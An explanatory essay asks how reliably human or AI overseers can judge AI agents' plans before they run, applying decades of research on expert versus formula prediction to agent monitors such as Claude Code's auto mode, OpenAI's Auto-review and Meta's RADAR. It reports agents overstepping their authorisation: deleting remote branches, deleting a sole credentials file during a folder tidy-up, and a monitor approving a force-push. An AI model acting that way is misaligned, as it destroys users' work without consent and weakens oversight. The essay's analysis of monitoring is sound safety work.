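# Can overseers reliably judge AI agents' plans before execution?

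## What it means to judge a plan before it runs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. People now leave agents to work for hours at a time, and some of what they do is hard to undo. One safeguard is to have the agent show its intended steps, the *plan*, so that an *overseer* can allow or block them before they run. A plan can be a page long or a single command. The overseer can be a person or another AI system. An AI system that oversees plans, or advises a person who does, is a *monitor*.

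*Plan review* means judging a plan before any part of it runs. It can prevent mistakes that would otherwise need repair, but it is difficult because the overseer has no results to look at. Much of the verdict is therefore a forecast, and we can measure how often such forecasts are right.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the safety checks in its coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Some branches are stored on the programmer's own machine, and others on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

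### Where the review can happen

If the agent had first written out its whole plan (list the remote branches, pick those with no recent work, delete them, report back), an overseer could have judged it before anything ran. Anthropic's documentation describes a plan mode in Claude Code in which the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit source files until the user approves. *Osprey* (2025) describes an agent framework for particle accelerators that generates a complete plan before it calls any tool, so that operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps before anything changes in the machine. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls the reviewer the verifier, which can be a human expert, a second language model or a set of rules. If the verifier is a model, the paper recommends a different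 model or prompt from the planner's, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

The overseer can also wait and judge a single action, here the delete command, when the agent tries to run it. Most commercial monitors work at this point. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a walled-off environment that limits what the agent can touch. The other 720 needed to reach outside it and went to the monitor, which approved 713 and denied 7.

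A high-level plan and the commands that carry it out show an overseer different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. For example, "Delete stale branches" may look fine as a plan even though the pattern in the delete command also matches a branch somebody updated yesterday. An overseer who sees only the command can see the pattern but not what the user wanted. Humans also cannot approve each action once agents run long chains of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is.

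Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This gap may exist only because plans give users more to disagree with, so it doesn't prove that people judge plans better. A user can reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, while most single commands are routine.

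Approval can also be used during training to change what the agent proposes in future. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer estimates how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent receives that estimate as reward in place of reward for what later happens. The overseer can draw on human ratings, a model of those ratings or even a prediction market, but not on the observed consequences of the action. An overseer in such a scheme would give the proposed branch deletion a low score, and training would make similar proposals rarer. Wrongly allowing one deletion to run loses some branches, but repeatedly making the same error in training teaches the agent to keep proposing such deletions.

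### Three questions inside one verdict

When an overseer approves or rejects the branch deletion, that one decision covers whether the plan will work, whether it will cause harm, and whether the user authorised it.

The plan will work only if the pattern matches the old branches and no others. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives AI supervisors a task of this kind. Each supervisor watches an agent in a simulated back office. Before every irreversible action, it must either let the agent proceed or replace the action with another, which it can do only once per run. It does not know how the run will end. Letting the agent make a mistake counts against the supervisor, and so does disrupting a run that would have succeeded.

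Harm is harder to judge than it looks. Anthropic treats the deletion as irreversible and destructive. But according to Git's *Remote Branches*, the command basically removes a pointer on the server. The server generally keeps the underlying data until a periodic clear-out, so an accidental deletion is often easy to recover from. Both descriptions can be right, because the damage is minor if a colleague notices the same afternoon, but the work may be gone if nobody notices until after the clear-out. The overseer has to guess which will happen, since the plan doesn't include that information.

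Authorisation is a different question, because the overseer has to judge what the user already agreed to from the user's words and their context. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an action as *overeager* if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment or reads from a location marked in advance as sensitive. In the paper's leading example, a user asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files, and Claude Code deletes all five, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system. By the ordinary measure the agent completed its task, because it removed the unwanted files.

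The difficult part of that definition is A, because users rarely write it down. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code overstepped in none of their paired test scenarios when the prompt explicitly stated the scope, but in 17.1% when they removed only that statement. An overseer who reads "clean up old branches" lacks the same information about scope that the agent lacked.

Several groups now score these questions separately. *SNARE* (2026) gives every run two independent verdicts, one for finishing the task and one for overreach. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, rate from 1 to 10 how far an agent went past its mandate and, on a second scale, how serious the consequences were. The final decision still has to combine the answers. OpenAI lets its monitor approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough,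 and Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a similar policy at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. They explain that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another, depending on the request and on how serious a mistake would be.

Monitors seem to go wrong in judging what the user has consented to. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its monitor had let through and found that in most of them the monitor had spotted the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered it. In one case, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Under Anthropic's current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, so "You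 can force-push" is not enough. Overrides in OpenAI's *Auto-review* are narrower still, since overruling a denial permits only one retry of that exact action.

Waiting to see whether the user minds gives only limited evidence of whether they consented. If the deletion goes ahead and nobody ever misses a branch, the forecast of harm has been answered, but the agent still did something the user may never have asked for. If a colleague loses a week of work, the user will probably insist that the request covered local branches only, and may believe it, though the distinction may never have crossed their mind when they typed it. The user's answer is the best evidence available, but it doesn't settle the matter. Even more careful labels leave some uncertainty. A second round of labelling on 50 of Qu and colleagues' runs reached an agreement of 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement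 and 0 is what chance would produce. Lim and Neo have their judge flag verdicts that were a "tough call". A monitor's accuracy about consent therefore has to be measured against a careful reading of the request rather than against what happened next.

### How to score a reviewer

This hypothetical example considers only harm, because harm is easier to score. Of 100 plans, 3 would do damage if they ran. A reviewer states a probability of harm for each plan and blocks every plan above 10%.

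| Stated chance of harm | Decision | Harmful plans | Harmless plans | All plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Block | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | Allow | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all plans that are harmful, here 3%. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful plans that the reviewer allows, here one in three, or 33%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless plans that the reviewer blocks, here 8 in 97, or about 8%. Many papers call the last two the false-negative and false-positive rates.

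The 10% line is the *threshold*, the score above which the reviewer blocks a plan. Raising it means blocking fewer harmless plans but missing more harmful ones. At 25%, this reviewer would block nothing and so miss all three harmful plans. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would catch all three but also block the 97 harmless plans.

Two more terms describe the scores themselves, regardless of the threshold. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank harmful plans above harmless ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful plan scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Here that chance is 79%, compared with 50% for random scores and 100% for a perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of plans that turn out to be harmful. Of the ten plans scored at 20%, two were harmful, an exact match; of the ninety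 scored at 1%, one was harmful, which is close. If the reviewer had given those ten plans 90% instead of 20%, discrimination would be the same but calibration would be very poor.

A reviewer who approves every plan without reading it judges 97 out of 100 correctly. The reviewer in the table judges 91 correctly, blocking 2 that should be blocked and allowing 89 that should be allowed. The reviewer who reads nothing therefore has higher accuracy, despite a miss rate of 100%.

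Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when a US Army Signal Corps sergeant named Finley published experimental tornado forecasts that were more than 95% correct. *The Finley affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how quickly that figure drew the attention of others. Tornadoes are rare, so most of the correct forecasts were of no tornado. On one measure in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, the forecasts were 36% better than chance, which shows real skill but is much less impressive than 95%.

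The same caution applies to approval rates. OpenAI's monitor approved 713 of 720 actions, so it seldom gets in the way, but this rate doesn't measure how many of the 713 it should have stopped.

### Reading the plan or applying a rule

An overseer can reach a verdict by *holistic judgement*, known in older research as clinical prediction, which means weighing the evidence in their head. For the branch deletion, the overseer reads the request, looks through the list of branches, notices that one has a colleague's name and changed yesterday, and decides that the deletion should not go ahead.

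*Statistical prediction*, also known as mechanical or actuarial prediction, applies a fixed formula or table to the evidence. A simple version might add one point if the target is on a shared server, another if the user did not name it, and another if somebody other than the agent created it. The overseer then looks up what share of past plans with that total did harm. Somebody still has to collect the facts, but how much each one counts is set in advance.

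An *outcome-based rule* is cruder. It is a simple fixed rule for allowing or blocking plans, derived from how similar past plans turned out. An example would be "Block any deletion of a remote branch that the agent did not create", if the record showed that such deletions went wrong too often. Claude Code shipped with a similar-looking rule. Its default rules from March 2026, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, list deleting remote branches among the things to block. Whether such a rule is outcome-based depends on the record behind it. A log of incidents is not enough to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out the deletions that nobody complained about.

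Working systems mix these methods. In Claude Code, fixed rules that the user has set can block an action before any monitor sees it. Anthropic's monitor then checks the remaining actions against written block rules, a list of exceptions, and the user's intent, in that order. The last check is holistic judgement, even though a machine performs it.

Each of these designs makes an assumption about where judgement helps. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about seventy years, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Agent plans may be different, because the overseer can read all the proposed steps and because an agent trained to win approval may learn to write plans that read well. How accurate is an overseer who reads a plan before it runs, and when does reading the whole plan work better than a simple rule built from past outcomes?

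## What studies of expert and statistical prediction found

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about how professionals predict what will happen to people, such as which prisoners will reoffend or which patients will recover. Parole boards and hospital staff usually make these predictions by reading the file, thinking about it and perhaps discussing it with colleagues. Meehl asked whether they would be right more often if they put the same facts into a formula, and researchers have been making that comparison ever since.

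### Gathering evidence and combining it

Somebody first gathers the evidence, for instance by interviewing the prisoner, and then a person or a formula combines it into a forecast. Meehl's question was only about the second step. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics often mistake this for a contest between test scores and human impressions. But a psychologist can form an impression from test scores, and a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", coded as 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't.

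In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman built a scale from 30 items to predict which patients would improve. The items ranged from plain facts, such as how long the illness had lasted, to highly interpretive judgments, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the scale was right about 85% and the staff about 49%. Staff also rated the outcomes at a meeting, which probably made their forecasts look more accurate than they were.

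A study of Hodgkin's disease, then an untreatable cancer, separates the two stages most clearly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe how pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then gave each patient an overall severity rating. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same nine ratings did predict survival, though modestly, so the pathologists had seen useful information in the slides that they lost when they made their overall ratings.

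In the branch deletion from the previous section, a reader gathers evidence by noticing that one branch carries a colleague's name, and combines evidence when deciding how much the name should count against the plan. So the research casts doubt on letting the reader do the combining unaided, but not on having a person or an AI monitor read plans closely.

### How often the formulas won

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess used the records of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois to count how many of 21 equally weighted factors were favourable for each offender. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every case.

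In 1943 another researcher, Sarbin, compared college counsellors with a formula that used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both figures, plus several more tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the formula did, and men's less well. By 1954 about 20 such studies existed, and in all of them a formula had done at least as well as the experts. Meehl originally counted one as a win for the experts, but a later check of its statistics showed a tie.

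*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl had already described its design. Each study had to test human judgement and a formula on the same people. The formula never had information that the expert lacked, and in most studies the expert had more. The researchers left out comparisons in which experts could skip hard cases but the formula was applied to every case. They counted a study as a draw unless the difference in accuracy was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct.

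By one count, formulas did substantially better than experts in 64 studies, experts did substantially better in 8, and neither had a substantial advantage in the other 64. Grove and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The 64-to-8 count comes from the analysis most favorable to formulas, but in every analysis many studies showed no substantial difference and few clearly favored experts. Training and experience made little difference to how experts compared with formulas, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

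A 2006 meta-analysis looked only at mental health practitioners. It compared their accuracy with that of formulas, using 92 measurements from 67 studies across 56 years of research. Formulas were again somewhat more accurate. Their advantage was 13% in the most stringent set of studies, which supplied 48 of the measurements.

Hiring and university admissions are closer to plan review, because someone has to accept or reject each candidate before seeing any results. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) gathered 25 samples from 17 studies. It measured accuracy as the correlation between forecast and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

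| Outcome predicted | Samples | Formula | Formula, corrected for a new group | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic success | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The corrected column estimates how well the same weights would predict outcomes in a new sample, since weights fitted to one group of people always seem a little more accurate on that group than they would be on another. After correction, the formulas still have a clear lead for job performance, training and grades, but no lead for the other two outcomes. The training result is based on only 188 people. In the uncorrected figures, experts predicted better than the formulas in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students.

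### Where experts did better

Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which experts could specialise, so they looked for what the eight studies that favoured the experts had in common. They found no pattern in the subject or the type of expert. They argue that a few such results would occur by chance among 136 studies, and the experts' extra information probably explains the rest.

Medicine is the most likely exception. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies that compared doctors with standard scoring systems during a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. The doctors were better at predicting who would die. Accuracy was measured as the odds of a "will die" forecast among patients who died, divided by the same odds among patients who survived. This ratio was 1.92 times as high for doctors as for the scoring systems, with a 95% confidence interval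 of 1.19 to 3.08. Neither was especially accurate, and the paper concludes that such early forecasts are of limited use for decisions. A separate review of diagnostic rules found that they, too, were rarely better than doctors' judgement in the few studies available. The review attributed the differences largely to where each method set its threshold.

These results don't necessarily mean that doctors combine evidence well. In one intensive-care study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, the doctors had examined the patients and taken histories, and the scoring system did not include what they noticed. A newer version of the system later did better than doctors' judgement. The comparison is still a fair test of which to use on the ward that day, because a formula cannot use facts that nobody has recorded. A person who reads a whole plan has a similar advantage over a rule that uses only three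 of its features.

### Why formulas win

Part of the answer is that people are inconsistent. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured how much this reduces their accuracy, using material that Meehl had collected. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had looked at 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For every psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' real diagnoses to calculate the weights, so each model only imitated one psychologist.

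In 25 of the 29 cases, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was .31 for the models and .28 for the psychologists. The result mostly held on unseen cases. Models built from a tenth of the patients beat their psychologists on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons. Goldberg's explanation is that psychologists get bored or tired and rate the same scores differently at different times, while a model always rates them the same way.

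The size of this effect comes out of an equation for a judge's accuracy:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings, so it falls when the judge is erratic. G measures how closely those two weighted sums agree. C covers everything else the judge might know, and it is high if the judge departs from their usual weights in the right cases. The model never departs from its weights, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

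Goldberg's averages were .68 for G, .46 for Rₑ, .77 for Rₛ and .08 for C. For the typical psychologist, the first part of the equation comes to .24 and the second to .05, for a total of .29, which matches the measured .28 apart from rounding. For the model, .68 × .46 gives .31. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore gained .07 through consistency and lost .05 from real insight that the psychologist's weights didn't capture. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small across this kind of research.

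Averaging several people's ratings also removes much of the inconsistency. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached .35, better than the typical model, and modeling that average did not improve it. Kuncel and colleagues think averaging across raters is the most promising way to improve expert forecasts, although it requires several reviews of every case.

A simple formula that added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached .44 on the same patients, well above any of these averages. Most of the gap between the psychologists and the formula therefore came from which scores the formula counted and in which direction, rather than from inconsistency.

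Tuning the weights precisely matters much less. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested weights that were not chosen to predict well. Using data from five studies, they put all the cues on a common scale and gave each one a weight of random size in the right direction. They repeated this 10,000 times for each study, and also tried giving every cue the same weight.

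| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
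| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not reported |

In all five studies, random weights on average did at least as well as the human judges, and equal weights did better than the judges. Equal weights reached .97 in the ellipse experiment, even though the experimenters had produced the true values by multiplying the cues together in pairs, not by taking a weighted sum.

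This works because different sets of weights give similar answers as long as the directions are right. If two cues are unrelated, scores that count one double correlate .80 with scores that count the other double. Carefully fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the data, and Dawes says they need at least 15 or 20 past cases per cue before they beat equal weights. Fitted weights predicted clearly better in the psychosis study, which had 78 patients per cue, but equal weights predicted better in the two grade studies, which had nine students per cue. Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights gave the best results across their 136 studies, so they are worth using when there are enough past cases.

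A doctor once asked Dawes whether one of these crude formulas could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In data on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with 2 of the 30 happy ones.

Formulas built from past outcomes also account for luck. Dawes and colleagues give the example of a parolee who happens to meet old friends in the first few days out of prison. Nobody can predict such a meeting, so an expert reasoning through the prisoner's story has to guess at it or leave it out. A table of past parolees' outcomes already reflects such meetings, because some of those parolees met old friends and went back to crime. The table also gives the base rate, which people tend to overlook when a case looks alarming.

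### An example with three cues

The points rule for deletions from the previous section gives one point each for a shared server, a target the user did not name and a target the agent did not create. In an example with invented numbers, a team has let 1,000 deletions run and recorded what happened.

| Points | Deletions | Did harm | Share that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
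| 2 | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

According to the record, nine in ten deletions with two of the three warning signs are harmless, because harm is rare overall. A reviewer who sees two signs may well expect trouble.

If the team blocks every deletion with two or three points, it stops 36 of the 50 harmful deletions and 164 of the 950 harmless ones, for a miss rate of 28% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. A reviewer who tries to follow the same policy but gets distracted and gives the opposite verdict on one deletion in ten would have a miss rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. Inconsistency raises both error rates, whereas changing the threshold lowers one and raises the other.

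The example also shows why the weights matter so little. Three warning signs, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, which makes 28 pairs to rank. In 19 of those pairs, one combination has all the warning signs of the other and at least one more, so any positive weights rank them the same way. Equal weights leave another six pairs tied. In the remaining three, one combination has a single sign and the other has the remaining two, and equal weights rank the one with two signs as worse. Different weights can reverse at most one of those three rankings, because only one sign can outweigh the other two combined.

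Choosing between two points and three for a shared server would at most break the ties and reverse one pair. Scoring a factor in the wrong direction does far more damage. If the rule subtracted a point when somebody else had created the target, it would reverse six pairs and leave four more tied.

### Objections

The evidence gives little support to professionals' frequent objection that the studies tested the wrong experts. Dawes heard this objection from a university vice-president, who was sure that better judges would do better. Goldberg's most accurate psychologist reached .39, short of the simple formula's .44, and nobody could have known in advance which of the 29 to pick. In a study of bankruptcy, 43 bank loan officers tried to say which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. They were right about 74% of the firms on average. Dividing each firm's assets by its liabilities sorted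 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers beat that. Practice doesn't seem to close the gap either. Grove and Meehl describe an experiment in which judges learned the right answer after each of 861 cases and still fell well short of a formula with four equally weighted scores.

Some of these experiments can also be criticized for withholding evidence that experts normally use. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients, and might have done better if they had. But in most of the 136 studies the expert had more information than the formula, and the extra information seldom helped. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, interviewers who had met prisoners and read their files rated the risk of releasing them. None of their ratings correlated more than .06 with any measure of parole failure over the following year, while a formula using three facts from the file reached .22. The comparison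 was somewhat unfair to the interviewers. The parole board followed their recommendations in all but one case, so the outcomes, which cover only released prisoners, leave out many of the people the interviewers thought most dangerous.

Experts also argue that they can spot rare facts that should override a formula, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. Such facts exist, but experts would have beaten the formula overall if they had usually been right when they departed from it.

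Critics have a stronger case when they say that the average gain from statistical prediction is small. In half of the 136 studies, the two methods did about equally well. Grove and Meehl answer that the cheaper method should be used in such cases. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Small differences can also add up over many decisions. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that an employer that hires three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the evidence in their heads.

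A formula can predict better than the person it replaces and still be too weak to rely on for an irreversible decision. Dawes describes a dean who dismissed a formula with a correlation of .4, compared with .2 for the admissions committee, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula explained 16% of the variation in student success and the committee 4%. He is right that the formula is the better choice, but the dean's objection also has merit. The parole formula easily outperformed the interviewers, yet it explained about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

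The last objection is that a rule may work only on the people whose records produced it. Ordinary overfitting is easy to deal with by testing the rule on new cases or by using equal weights, which don't have to be fitted to data. It is harder to make sure that a rule will work in a new place. Grove and Meehl know of no evidence that formulas lose their advantage when one clinic borrows them from another, and they point out that an expert's experience also comes from somewhere else. They advise counting the rule's hits and misses over a few hundred cases and rebuilding it if it does badly. They are confident mainly because of the finding that weights hardly matter as long as every cue still counts in the right direction. Kuncel and colleagues say that nobody has seen a cue change direction in hiring, where the people being judged and their jobs change slowly. AI agents change much faster,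 so their overseers can't assume that cues will keep counting in the same direction.

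## When that record applies to agent plans

Since formulas have usually predicted at least as well as experts, an organisation might stop asking overseers to weigh each plan and have them apply an outcome-based rule instead. The argument for doing so rests on five premises:

1. The verdict predicts an outcome that somebody can define in advance, such as whether a deletion will destroy work.
2. A computer can read the facts that bear on that outcome.
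3. Similar plans keep coming up.
4. Somebody finds out how those plans turned out.
5. The right measure of an overseer is average performance over many plans.

Even if all five are true, the argument applies only to forecasts of success and harm, not to whether the user consented. A short proof supports the argument for those forecasts.

### Why formulas win under these conditions

Recht argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that statistical rules beat intuition almost by definition when the problem takes this form. His proof starts with a forecaster who must state a probability, p, for each case, which for plans is the chance of harm. The forecaster knows a fixed list of facts about each plan. In the deletion example from the previous section, those facts amount to a count of warning signs from 0 to 3. The outcome, y, is 1 if the plan does harm and 0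 if it doesn't. Everyone agrees beforehand on a penalty, S(p, y), for stating p when the outcome is y, and the forecaster's score is the average penalty over all the plans.

Two plans with the same facts look identical to the forecaster, so they must get the same p. Recht can therefore sort the plans into groups with identical facts. If q is the share of a group's plans that do harm, the group's average penalty is

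q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

and the overall result is the average across groups, weighted by their size. The forecaster can choose the best p for each group separately. Once the penalty is fixed, the only thing in the expression that differs between groups is q, so the best forecast depends only on how often plans in that group do harm.

A common penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)², which is lowest on average when p = q. In the invented record of 1,000 deletions, 10% of those with two warning signs did harm. A forecaster who says 10% for every such deletion has an average penalty of 0.09. One who is alarmed by the two signs and says 30% averages 0.13.

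The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to allow or block a plan. If allowing a harmful plan is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the overseer should block every group in which more than 5% of plans are harmful. In the example, the overseer should block deletions with two or three signs.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree on how to score decisions, the score determines the best way to make them. But the proof only compares forecasters who have the same facts, and an overseer who reads the whole plan may have more. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) raises this objection about medicine, where the success of formulas over doctors with the same information doesn't by itself show that doctors should follow guidelines instead of their own judgement. In the earlier studies, experts' extra information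 seldom helped them, which partly answers the objection, but that finding is about those experts and doesn't follow from Recht's proof.

The rule can't usefully include everything the overseer sees. If the list of facts is the full text of the plan, every group contains a single plan, and q is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which until the plan runs. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued similarly in 1942 that a particular delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, whatever the average for delinquents from similar homes. Recht quotes a reply from the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who pointed out that if every patient were unique, doctors could learn nothing from their earlier patients either. A forecast therefore needs groups broad enough to include past cases, whether those are recorded in a table or remembered by a person.

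The other weak point is that the forecaster needs q for future plans but has it only for past ones. Recht warns that statistical rules become less effective over time. Technology companies constantly retrain theirs, but medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. For agents, a single model update could change every q in the table.

### What expert judgement needs

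An overseer's intuition won't necessarily work where a rule fails. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying skilled experts such as fire commanders, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert needs long practice in it, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

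Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-term political forecasters meet neither condition, and in a 15-year study, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can't tell from their own confidence which situation they are in, because people who lack skill also have compelling intuitions.

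Kahneman and Klein also list what a good algorithm needs: an adequate set of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change. Apart from the cost, these are close to what the expert needs. Valid cues supply the algorithm's variables, clear feedback requires a measurable outcome, and long practice requires similar cases. If conditions keep changing, both the expert's knowledge and the algorithm go out of date.

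An overseer therefore can't justify reading the plan just by showing that a formula would do badly, since both may fail for the same reason. When cues are weak but still useful, the formula does better, partly because it can pick up patterns too faint for people to notice. It also does better in extremely predictable settings, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention.

The overlap is incomplete because an expert can bring experience from a previous job that isn't in the current employer's records, and can respond to cues nobody has written down, as the nurses did.

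### Three kinds of plan

One agent might plan to push a small code change to a shared repository, another to restructure a company's customer database, and a third to run a month of computer experiments to find a cheaper battery material.

| Premise | Routine push | One-off database migration | Month-long research project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable outcome | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Machine-readable facts | Mostly | Partly | Very few |
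| Similar cases | Thousands | A few | Almost none |
| Observed outcomes | Yes, for pushes that run | Some damage appears late | Late and ambiguous |
| Average performance is the right measure | Usually | No | Doubtful |

A routine code push most closely resembles the problems Meehl studied. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Few of these changes cause severe incidents, and the company can trace many outages to a particular change.

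Meta already uses such records to decide which changes need a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Some changes come from an AI agent that follows *runbooks*, stored instructions for a type of task such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if its changes over the past 60 days caused no production incidents, engineers seldom reverted or rejected them, and there were enough of them to judge. The rule depends almost entirely on outcomes, so if two runbooks make identical changes but one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed.

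But it is only one layer of the system. A statistical model also scores each change for the risk of an incident, and a language model reads the code. Most AI-written changes can go in without human review only if all the layers agree. RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

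Those ratios don't show that RADAR judges changes better than people do, because Meta designed it to take the low-risk ones. Incidents and reverts are also imperfect measures of whether a change was faulty. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a harmless change as a precaution, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused a failure. Still, a rule is a sensible default for routine pushes. The main danger is that a new model will behave differently from the one behind the good record, and a 60-day window limits how long the old model's results count.

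Suppose the agent's plan for the database migration is to copy customers' addresses into a new table and then delete the old column. Success is fairly easy to define, because it means that no data is lost and every program that uses the database keeps working. A computer can check whether a backup exists and whether the agent has tested the migration on a copy. But the most important fact may be specific to this company, for example that a billing program that runs once a quarter still reads the old column.

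Hill's reply applies here, because even a one-off migration has parts that have happened before. A team could group it with every earlier plan that deleted a column. But one company might have only 30 of those, and they would differ in size, purpose and the programs that depend on them. A failure rate estimated from so few cases would be mostly guesswork.

An experienced engineer may have an advantage over the rule here. Databases are highly predictable, mistakes often show up quickly, and the engineer may have carried out hundreds of migrations for other employers. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would then hold for the engineer but not for the company's log. They wouldn't hold for a manager who approves two migrations a year, and it is unclear whether they hold for an AI monitor that has read about many migrations but has had no feedback on whether its own verdicts were right. Much of the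 engineer's work is also checking current facts rather than forecasting, such as searching the code for programs that still read the old column.

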